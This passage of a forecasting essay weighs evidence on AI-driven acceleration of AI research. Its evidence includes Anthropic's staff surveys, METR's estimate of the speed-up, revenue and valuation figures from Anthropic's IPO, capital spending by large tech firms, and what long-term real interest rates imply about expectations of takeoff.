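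Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The AI Futures Project reads the company's surveys as showing that coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, described by gentic.news, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview. By October, according to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

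Infobae reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because staff had answered them quickly on Slack and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, question wording and framing. METR's own research had also shown that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

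The growth in these answers may be more reliable than their level. If staff always claimed three times their true gain, the true gain would still double as quickly as the surveys suggest. But staff may exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic, or as their employer talks more about AI that improves itself.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also measures how much of its research Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AL4 work rose from less than 1% of the total in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

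*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded each kind. The result is therefore self-reported, and Anthropic's own product did the grading.

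In Zvi's post on METR's report, Benjamin Todd extends the trend and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data is weak support for that projection. The index also measures a share of the work, not its speed. If the work at AL4 had taken 26% of staff time, and supervising Claude took no time, handing it over would raise output by at most a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35.

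Supervising AI takes a lot of time. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an internal Anthropic study found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI accounted for 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. The Russian article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more.

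OpenAI similarly claims in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

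In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report a rare outside test. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit METR's finding that models are weaker at judgment than at coding.

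Anthropic has some evidence that judgment is improving too. In its test of choosing the next step in a research session, the best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. But choosing a step in a project someone else designed is easier than deciding which project is worth doing, so this doesn't contradict what Kirgis and colleagues found.

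### Has progress doubled?

The most direct evidence is METR's estimate in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

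The published calculation gave a factor of 1.9, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

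The choice of index may also matter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's. He would give Anthropic's index more weight because those skills matter most for automating research. But the index could also rise quickly just because Anthropic had concentrated on coding.

Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of 2, treating a sustained doubling of the speed of progress as an early warning. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up from AI below that level. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found no sustained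 doubling, though it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

The estimates behind these verdicts are close, even though the verdicts sound contradictory. The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Both 1.7 and 1.97 lie inside METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A tester should record the estimate and its range, because a small change in the data can turn a "no" at this threshold into a "yes".

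METR guesses that AI accounts for only about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, it would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI speeds it up by a factor of 2/1.2, or 1.67. The same calculation gives 1.3 for the estimate of 1.4 that includes other companies. Zvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

The multiplier in *AI 2027* counts only algorithmic progress, so these figures have to be converted before they can be compared with it. If algorithms provide half of all progress, an overall speed-up of 1.67 implies a multiplier of about 2.3, and one of 1.3 implies about 1.6. The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. The higher estimate is therefore roughly on schedule for autumn 2026, and the lower one is more than half a year late. The AI Futures Project calculated that AI's contribution was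 five months ahead, so the result depends on the method here too.

Progress can also accelerate because people invent new methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained in a new way and aren't a sign that AI does the research. Most of that acceleration falls within METR's baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025, so it doesn't explain the later acceleration. But METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Of the possible causes, it confidently rules out only faster growth in training compute.

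### Projecting uplift forward

The AI Futures Project uses coding uplift to forecast the Automated Coder. It assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. If uplift is u now and the gain doubles every d months, then reaching an uplift of U takes

months = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. That is 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Other inputs give very different dates:

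| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | 4.2 | Early 2030 |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 6.6 | Early 2032 |

The target matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full model, adds less than four months.

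The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's surveys. When uplift rises from 1.25 to 4, the gain above 1 grows twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or about one every two months. The project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. His reasons for caution are sensible, but the doubling time affects the predicted date more than any other number, and it is still a personal judgment based on self-reports.

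If we run the model backwards with Kokotajlo's inputs, it gives an uplift of about 1.3 for November 2025, slightly above METR's 1.2 for the returning developers, a figure METR considers too low. For April 2025 the model gives 1.1, while METR measured a slowdown. An exponential cannot reproduce the change from a slowdown to a speedup, because doubling a negative gain never makes it positive. The model may still predict future uplift well, but we have too little history to test it.

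The date also refers to coding, not to research as a whole. If coding became 20 times faster, the researcher in the earlier example would get a research-labour uplift of only 1.6. A takeoff would still need AI to improve at the rest of her work.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Even a real doubling would not necessarily lead to a takeoff. According to METR's summary, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

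AI can speed up AI research without making progress keep accelerating. Suppose every 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 6% improvement. That 6% then leads to another 3.6%, and so on, with the gains shrinking until they total about 25%. If the further improvement were 11% instead, each round would be larger than the last and progress would keep accelerating. An early doubling of the speed of progress is consistent with either case. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

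Naam's analysis of OpenAI's research tasks suggests the weaker kind of feedback. If agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, someone has to check most of their longer work, and that person's time limits the speed-up. This counts against extrapolating METR's estimate to full automation within a year. It doesn't refute the estimate itself, since METR also heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

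The best way to measure how much AI helps would be an experiment inside an AI company. The company could withhold its newest models from randomly chosen research teams for a month or two, then have outsiders compare what the teams achieved. METR has considered randomising by person instead of by task, which stops developers from holding back their favourite tasks but needs many more participants to detect an effect. A company facing competition would also be reluctant to slow down half its researchers.

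Without such an experiment, the best evidence would be the speed of progress at several companies over a full year, after subtracting the effect of growth in computing power. A speed three times that of 2024–2025, and still rising at the end of the year, would be very strong evidence for a fast takeoff. If this result had a 50% chance under the fast scenario and a 2% chance under the slow one, the likelihood ratio would be 25. A speed that levelled off at around twice that of 2024–2025 would suggest that AI had become a very good research tool without starting a runaway process. If progress were still below 1.5 times the 2024–2025 speed at the end of 2028, a takeoff before 2030 would look unlikely, even if staff reported large gains in their own productivity.

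## Reading revenues, valuations and investment

Company finances are much easier to check than research speed, because publicly traded companies must publish accounts. But reports about AI companies often confuse three quantities. *Revenue* is what customers pay now. A *valuation* is the price of the whole company at the latest share price, so it depends on what investors expect the company to earn later. *Capital spending* is the money firms put into chips and data centres on the basis of those expectations. A takeoff would probably raise all three, but so would a very successful ordinary product.

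Until late 2026, most figures for the leading AI developers came from leaks and company announcements. Anthropic then had to publish a prospectus before listing its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, in the largest listing on record.

### Anthropic's revenue

The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The quarterly figures come from two reports on the filings, Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic moves toward historic IPO as revenue reaches $16.3B* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Growth and the operating loss for the first quarter follow from the other figures by subtraction.

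| Period | Revenue | Growth on the previous period | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4-fold | −$3.0 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 12-fold | −$8.1 billion |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.73 billion | About 130% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

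The most widely quoted figure, which is not in the table, is Anthropic's *annualised revenue*, or run rate. Anthropic put it at about $81 billion on 31 October, up from $71 billion a month earlier. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) points out that a run rate scales up recent business to a full year and is not the same as reported annual revenue. Auditors check annual revenue, but each company decides how to calculate its run rate.

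A company's run rate can be far higher than its annual revenue when it is growing quickly. If revenue grows steadily by a factor g over a year, the run rate at the end of that year is ln(g)/(1 − 1/g) times the revenue booked during it. For tenfold growth that is about 2.6, so comparing one company's run rate with another's annual revenue can make the first look more than twice as big when they are the same size.

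Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. A company that grew by 144% every quarter would be 35 times as large after a year, while one that grew by 47% would be 4.7 times as large. Growth then held steady in October, when the rise from $71 billion to $81 billion was 14%, almost exactly the average monthly rate of the third quarter.

It is less clear why growth slowed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) mentions competition from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models did poorly for a while compared with its rivals', and expected growth to pick up again. Anthropic was also short of computing power and spent an extra $5 billion on it that quarter. If customers wanted more than the company could supply, slower growth is weak evidence about demand for AI.

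About $72 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued bonds that investors could convert into shares. The bonds count as debt, and their value rose with the value of the shares. The operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $693 million. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) misread the net loss, attributing it largely to the cost of computing.

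Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, since most of them pay by usage, but it is poor evidence about whether AI can work without supervision or speed up research. In a takeoff inside one company, revenue could even grow more slowly for a while, because the company could use chips for experiments instead of serving customers. This scenario is plausible, since Zvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to automate its own research.

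### Comparing revenue with *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion at the end of 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue averaged $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $68 billion in the third, so it probably passed $55 billion around the end of June. That is 15 months after the scenario was published, compared with the 21 months it predicted, which gives a pace multiplier of about 1.4.

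The result for OpenAI is closer to 1. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion in late November, almost 20% below its internal target. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so this figure is less reliable than Anthropic's. The AI Futures Project used OpenAI when it graded the scenario in February. Switching to whichever company is ahead would raise the multiplier without any change in the industry as a whole.

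Either way, revenue is on or ahead of the fast scenario's schedule. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the amounts are still small compared with the value of the work that AI might replace. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that knowledge workers accounted for more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025. Anthropic's revenue run rate is 0.2% of that. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly could accept such a figure without changing their mind, so a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or 2 seems about right.

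### Dating automation from revenue

The AI Futures Project also uses revenue to forecast the Automated Coder. The method has three steps:

1. Compare the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points.
2. Guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it reaches the Automated Coder.
3. Work out when the index will be high enough to produce that revenue.

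If R is current revenue and R* is the guess from step 2, the index has to rise by 15 × log₁₀(R*/R) points. The recent trend of 14 points a year corresponds to 8.6-fold annual revenue growth. The forecasters expected slower growth than the past trend, with a median of five- to sevenfold a year. The table starts from Anthropic's $81 billion in October 2026 and shows how much the date depends on the two main inputs. The revenue levels are only examples.

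| Revenue at the Automated Coder | Growth of 8.6 times a year | 4.7 times (third-quarter pace) | Twice a year's revenue each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | End of 2027 | June 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| $3 trillion | July 2028 | March 2029 | Early 2032 |
| $10 trillion | January 2029 | December 2029 | Late 2033 |

Nobody knows which row is right. A company could use an AI to replace its software engineers before that AI has earned any particular sum from customers, or even before it goes on sale. The AI Futures Project admits that the revenue threshold is less clear than the one for coding uplift, and gives uplift the most weight in its forecasts.

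Revenue also tracks the index less closely than the rule implies. Between August 2025 and September 2026 the best score rose by 17 points, which should have multiplied revenue by about 14. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue did grow twelvefold over the year, but some of that growth came from overtaking OpenAI, and the rule is about the *leading* company. OpenAI led at the end of 2025 with about $20 billion, and Anthropic led ten months later with $81 billion, so the leader's revenue grew only about 5.4 times a year.

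Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for its customers, none of which the index measures. Kokotajlo found it striking that revenue, uplift and time horizons all gave him roughly the same date. But he guessed the inputs for all three himself, and the project admits that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

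### What a valuation implies

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in its IPO. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, they opened at $111.50, and the company's valuation touched $2 trillion that day. The shares fell below $83 on 24 November and to $73.85 the next day. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that they hit a record of $122.18 on 3 December. They closed at $126 the next day.

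At that price, Anthropic's *market capitalisation*, which counts only existing shares, was $1.66 trillion. Its *fully diluted* valuation, which also counts shares it may still have to issue, for example to employees with share options, was about $2.3 trillion, based on about 18 billion shares in all. *AI 2027* gives its leading company a valuation of $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026. Private companies usually quote diluted valuations, so the diluted figure is the fairer comparison. By that measure Anthropic is roughly on schedule, though its market capitalisation is a third below the *AI 2027* figure.

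A common way to judge a valuation is to divide it by sales, but the result depends on which sales figure is used. On the day after Anthropic's debut, its diluted valuation of $1.6 trillion was about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), but only about 20 times its run rate.

Investors pay such a high multiple because they expect sales to grow. As growth slows, the multiple usually falls, so the company needs more revenue to justify the same price. El Cronista (2026) calculated how much revenue Anthropic would need to justify a valuation of $1.4 trillion, the top of the original price range. The other two rows extend the calculation.

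| Valuation | Revenue needed at 10 times sales | At 8 times | At 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | $140 billion | $175 billion | $280 billion |
| $2.0 trillion (debut-day high) | $200 billion | $250 billion | $400 billion |
| $2.5 trillion (*AI 2027*) | $250 billion | $313 billion | $500 billion |

These figures are on the low side, because investors also want a return for waiting. If they require 10% a year, a company worth $2 trillion today has to be worth $2.9 trillion in four years. PitchBook (2026), a research firm, estimated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40–50% left after the direct costs of serving customers. At the same ratio, a $2 trillion valuation would require revenue of roughly $700 billion to $930 billion.

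That would still not require a takeoff. Suppose AI tools made the world's knowledge workers 10% more productive. Anthropic estimates that these workers produce $40 trillion of value a year, so the gain would be worth $4 trillion. If AI companies charged a quarter of that, they would collect $1 trillion a year while people still did the work. Anthropic might not win enough of that market, and it has a reason to estimate high because it is selling shares. But a market of that size could easily support a $2 trillion valuation even if AI were only a very good tool.

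### Why share prices do not give the probability of takeoff

It is tempting to read a high valuation as the market's bet on takeoff. With only two possible futures, the valuation is

V = p × V_fast + (1 − p) × V_slow

where p is the probability of a fast takeoff, and V_fast and V_slow are what the shares would be worth today if investors knew which future was coming. Solving for p gives

p = (V − V_slow) / (V_fast − V_slow)

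We can observe V but not the other two values. V_fast is especially hard to estimate because it depends on both the total gains from takeoff and the share that reaches the company's shareholders.

Suppose V is $2 trillion, V_slow is $1 trillion and a takeoff would create gains worth $100 trillion today. If shareholders got 3% of those gains, V_fast would be $3 trillion and p would be 50%. If they got 10%, p would be 11%, and if they got half, p would be 2%. The same share price is therefore compatible with either an even chance of takeoff or almost none. With a 10% share, raising V_slow from $1 trillion to $1.8 trillion would also cut p from 11% to about 2%.

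Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the gains shareholders would get. Competition could pass most of the gains on to customers, and governments could tax them or take over the companies. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If shareholders expected to get almost nothing from a takeoff, V_fast would be below V_slow, and a greater chance of takeoff would lower the share price.

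Changes in price are also hard to interpret. With V_slow at $1 trillion and V_fast at $10 trillion, the rise from $73.85 to $122.18 would mean that the probability of takeoff went from about 4% to 13% in eight days. It's hard to believe the evidence changed that much. Funds that automatically copy an index don't consider the evidence at all, and Intropic, a firm that analyses share indexes, estimated that they could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. Interest rates also affect V, and a takeoff might raise them.

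A smaller change before the listing is more informative. After Anthropic disclosed some financial details at an investor event, some investors lowered their estimates of its value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. This suggests that they were valuing the company largely on how fast its sales were growing, but it doesn't show how likely they thought an intelligence explosion was.

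### What firms are staking

By November, Anthropic had committed to spending about $900 billion on computing power. Of this, more than $70 billion falls due within 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. Goel reports in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that Anthropic would have to make many of these payments even if demand fell short. The commitments are therefore better evidence of what the company believes than its executives' statements in interviews.

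The commitments imply ambitious revenue growth, but well short of takeoff. If "by 2030" means the end of that year and includes the first $70 billion, Anthropic will owe about $117 billion a year from late 2027. Its computing costs were 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. At the same ratio, it would need about $210 billion a year in revenue, or 2.6 times its October run rate.

The companies that build the data centres are staking even more. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

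| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billion | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. This is only a rough comparison for the five companies' spending, because they also spend abroad and on things other than AI, and the figures for 2027 are Wachter and Wachter's own estimates. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that the AI investment boom added less to American GDP growth in 2025 than to demand, since much of the equipment is imported.

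Wachter and Wachter use this spending to work out what the companies must believe about AI. They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each, output is z^(1−α) × K^α, where K is capital, z is productivity and α is one third. Firms buy capital until another dollar of it just pays for itself. The amount they want is then proportional to z, so if productivity triples, it triples too.

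The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and they were only replacing it, they owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of it. Their spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. The factor by which they must think productivity has risen is

(2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

where 0.75 and 1.75 allow for wear. By itself, a rise of this size would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, already far more than most studies of individual work tasks imply.

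In the paper's highest case, the addition reaches 58 points and AI makes up 39% of the economy. (The introduction gives about 40 points for the same case.) This requires productivity to jump twice more, by a factor of 2.7 each time, in 2029 and 2030. Wachter and Wachter give each jump a 50% chance because that represents the greatest uncertainty; they don't derive the figure from the spending. Only the 5 points follow from what companies have spent and plan to spend, so the upper end of the range is not evidence for a takeoff.

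For the years after 2030, they do derive a probability from share prices, and it has the problem described above. They infer from the low dividends on American shares that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year after inflation. If jumps in AI productivity supply all of that growth, the chance of a jump must be about 4% a year. But this assumes that investors demand a return 5 percentage points above that on safe bonds. If they demanded a return only 3 points above it, the same calculation would give 2.7%. The probability would be lower still if some of the dividend growth had nothing to do with AI.

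Their model also shows that companies are spending far less than they would want to if they were sure of a fast takeoff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter interpret as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times the AI sector's output at the end of 2027 in their model, and reaching it would take about three more jumps. But companies may be unable to get enough chips and electricity to spend more, so we can't conclude that they don't believe it will happen.

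Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* calls spending a good measure of what AI firms believe, but notes that the result rests on many assumptions. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge the main one, that the companies are not wasting their money. Each company might be building as if it would win the whole market, and their combined spending would then be too high for all of them to be right. When Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company separately, the factor ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the calculation would still imply a rise in productivity even with this kind of rivalry.

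### Suppliers as investors, and bubbles

Some investors in AI companies also sell to them. Alongside its listing, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to buyers that included Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each. Anthropic buys computing power from Google and Microsoft, and Nvidia and AMD make the chips. A supplier may accept a high share price if the money comes back as orders, so its investment is weaker evidence of what the shares are worth than an outsider's.

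The sums are too small to explain the whole boom. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, more than eleven times what Google invested in the private sale. Double counting is a more serious problem for anyone testing takeoff predictions. Anthropic's orders, Google's data centres and Nvidia's sales partly reflect the same expected demand, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

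These links could also spread financial problems from one company to another. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing to buy chips, and that if they lost that financing, Anthropic might get its computing power late or not at all. In the weeks around the listing, investors were already worried about how much the industry had borrowed.

A crash in AI shares would not show that the technology had failed. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone then needed, and many went bankrupt, but the internet grew as its supporters had predicted and its traffic later filled much of that cable. Investors had been roughly right about the technology but misjudged who would profit and when. A fall in AI shares is likely at some point in both a fast and a slow scenario, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

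A fall in AI share prices could delay a takeoff, because companies that can't raise money can't build data centres. If AI shares halved in 2027 but construction continued, a tester would have little reason to change any forecast. If the companies also cancelled a large part of their planned computing power, the tester should move the expected dates later, though the case for an eventual takeoff would be about as strong as before.

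## Reading long-term interest rates

Share prices depend on who would profit from a takeoff, which makes them a poor guide to how likely one is. Government bonds partly avoid this problem, because their payments don't depend on which AI company profits. The relevant measure is the *real interest rate*, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. In the United States, investors can estimate it from the yield on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. A bond's *yield* is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it until the government repays it, so yields rise when prices fall.

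*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argued that long-term real interest rates would already be high if investors expected a takeoff within a few decades. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer, and no reason if they expect it to kill them. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. Yet real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. The paper concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive for decades, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

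### The formula

In the standard model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²V

where ρ is impatience (how much people prefer spending now to spending later), g is the expected growth of consumption per person and δ is the annual chance of extinction. V is the variance of growth, a measure of uncertainty. People save more when the future is uncertain, which lowers the rate. Risk aversion, γ, describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much benefit from another dollar. If γ is 2, they get a quarter as much.

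*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), a longer paper by the same economists, sets ρ to 1% and γ to 1 and leaves out uncertainty and extinction. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. With γ at 2, the two rates would be 3% and 61%. An annual extinction risk of 2% would add two percentage points to each of these rates.

Those figures hold only if everyone is sure what will happen. A bond's price today is an average over the possible futures, and a future without a takeoff gets more weight than its probability alone would give it, because an extra dollar is worth more to people who haven't become rich. The table shows the yield on a ten-year inflation-protected bond under the same assumptions, with continuous compounding and a single payment at maturity. Growth is 1% a year unless there is a takeoff.

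| Chance of takeoff | Yield if takeoff brings 30% growth from the sixth year | Yield if takeoff kills everyone before the bond matures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 8.9% |

Investors who gave explosive growth a 10% chance would therefore raise the yield by less than one percentage point, which can easily happen for other reasons. If they put the chance at 50%, the rise would be hard to miss.

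Chow and colleagues list exceptions to the argument. If people care only about how much they consume compared with others, growth that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if AI keeps creating new products that people badly want, because extra money then stays valuable however rich they become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Under either exception, a risk of extinction would still raise rates in theory, but in practice people who fear extinction may go on saving for the futures in which they survive.

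### Evidence from ordinary growth

Chow and colleagues also checked whether expected growth and real rates move together in practice. They used yields on inflation-protected bonds where these existed. For a wider set of 89 countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts from the yields on ordinary government bonds. Where they could, they also subtracted an estimate of default risk based on the price of default insurance.

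Real rates were higher when forecasters expected more growth over the next ten years, and they rose when those forecasts rose. Higher ten-year rates also tended to precede faster growth over the following decade. To get better evidence of causation, the economists looked at bursts of valuable patents, which raise growth expectations for reasons that have little to do with interest rates. They found that real rates rose during these bursts too.

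Several earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship between real interest rates and growth. Chow and colleagues attribute this to how those studies estimated expected inflation, usually from past inflation. The time horizon also matters, because a central bank that raises rates slows the economy for a year or two, so high rates and low growth often occur together in the short run.

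This is decent evidence for the formula at normal growth rates. But none of these countries expected growth anywhere near 30%, so applying the formula to a takeoff is a long extrapolation.

### Yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how yields change when investors learn something new about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors thought that better AI brought explosive growth or extinction closer, yields should have risen.

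Long-term interest rates fell around AI model releases. At some maturities the average decline was more than 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and it lasted for about six weeks after a release. The decline usually began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model.

Many other things move bond yields over several weeks, so Andrews and Farboodi ran a *permutation test*. They picked 30 dates at random, with the same number in each calendar year as in the real list, and measured how yields changed around them. They did this 5,000 times to see how often chance produced a change as large as the real one. For a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release, the p-value was 0.039 after correcting for testing many bonds at once, meaning chance would produce such a result about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side,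 it was 0.132, which is not significant by the usual standard.

The test assumes that release dates are as good as random within a year. That would be wrong if, for example, one company's release prompted its rivals to hurry. To allow for this, a second test keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. It gave weaker results, with p-values of 0.080 and 0.150.

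The pattern was clearer when the researchers split the releases by whether the median Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases). Yields fell significantly only in the first group, where the corrected p-value for the shorter window was 0.007. A significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, but the researchers also ranked all 30 releases by how far the forecast moved. In the shorter window, yields fell most where the forecast had moved earlier by the most, but this relationship wasn't significant in the longer window.

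Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the size of the fall using a version of the formula above with γ set to 2. The average release lowered the expected real rate for years more than a decade ahead by about 0.098 points. If growth expectations explain all of this, investors lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.098/2 = 0.049 points per release. If extreme outcomes explain all of it, investors lowered their estimate of the annual chance of one by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here could be extinction or a world of such abundance that bonds no longer matter, because both have the same effect in the model. Changes in uncertainty seem to have had little effect.

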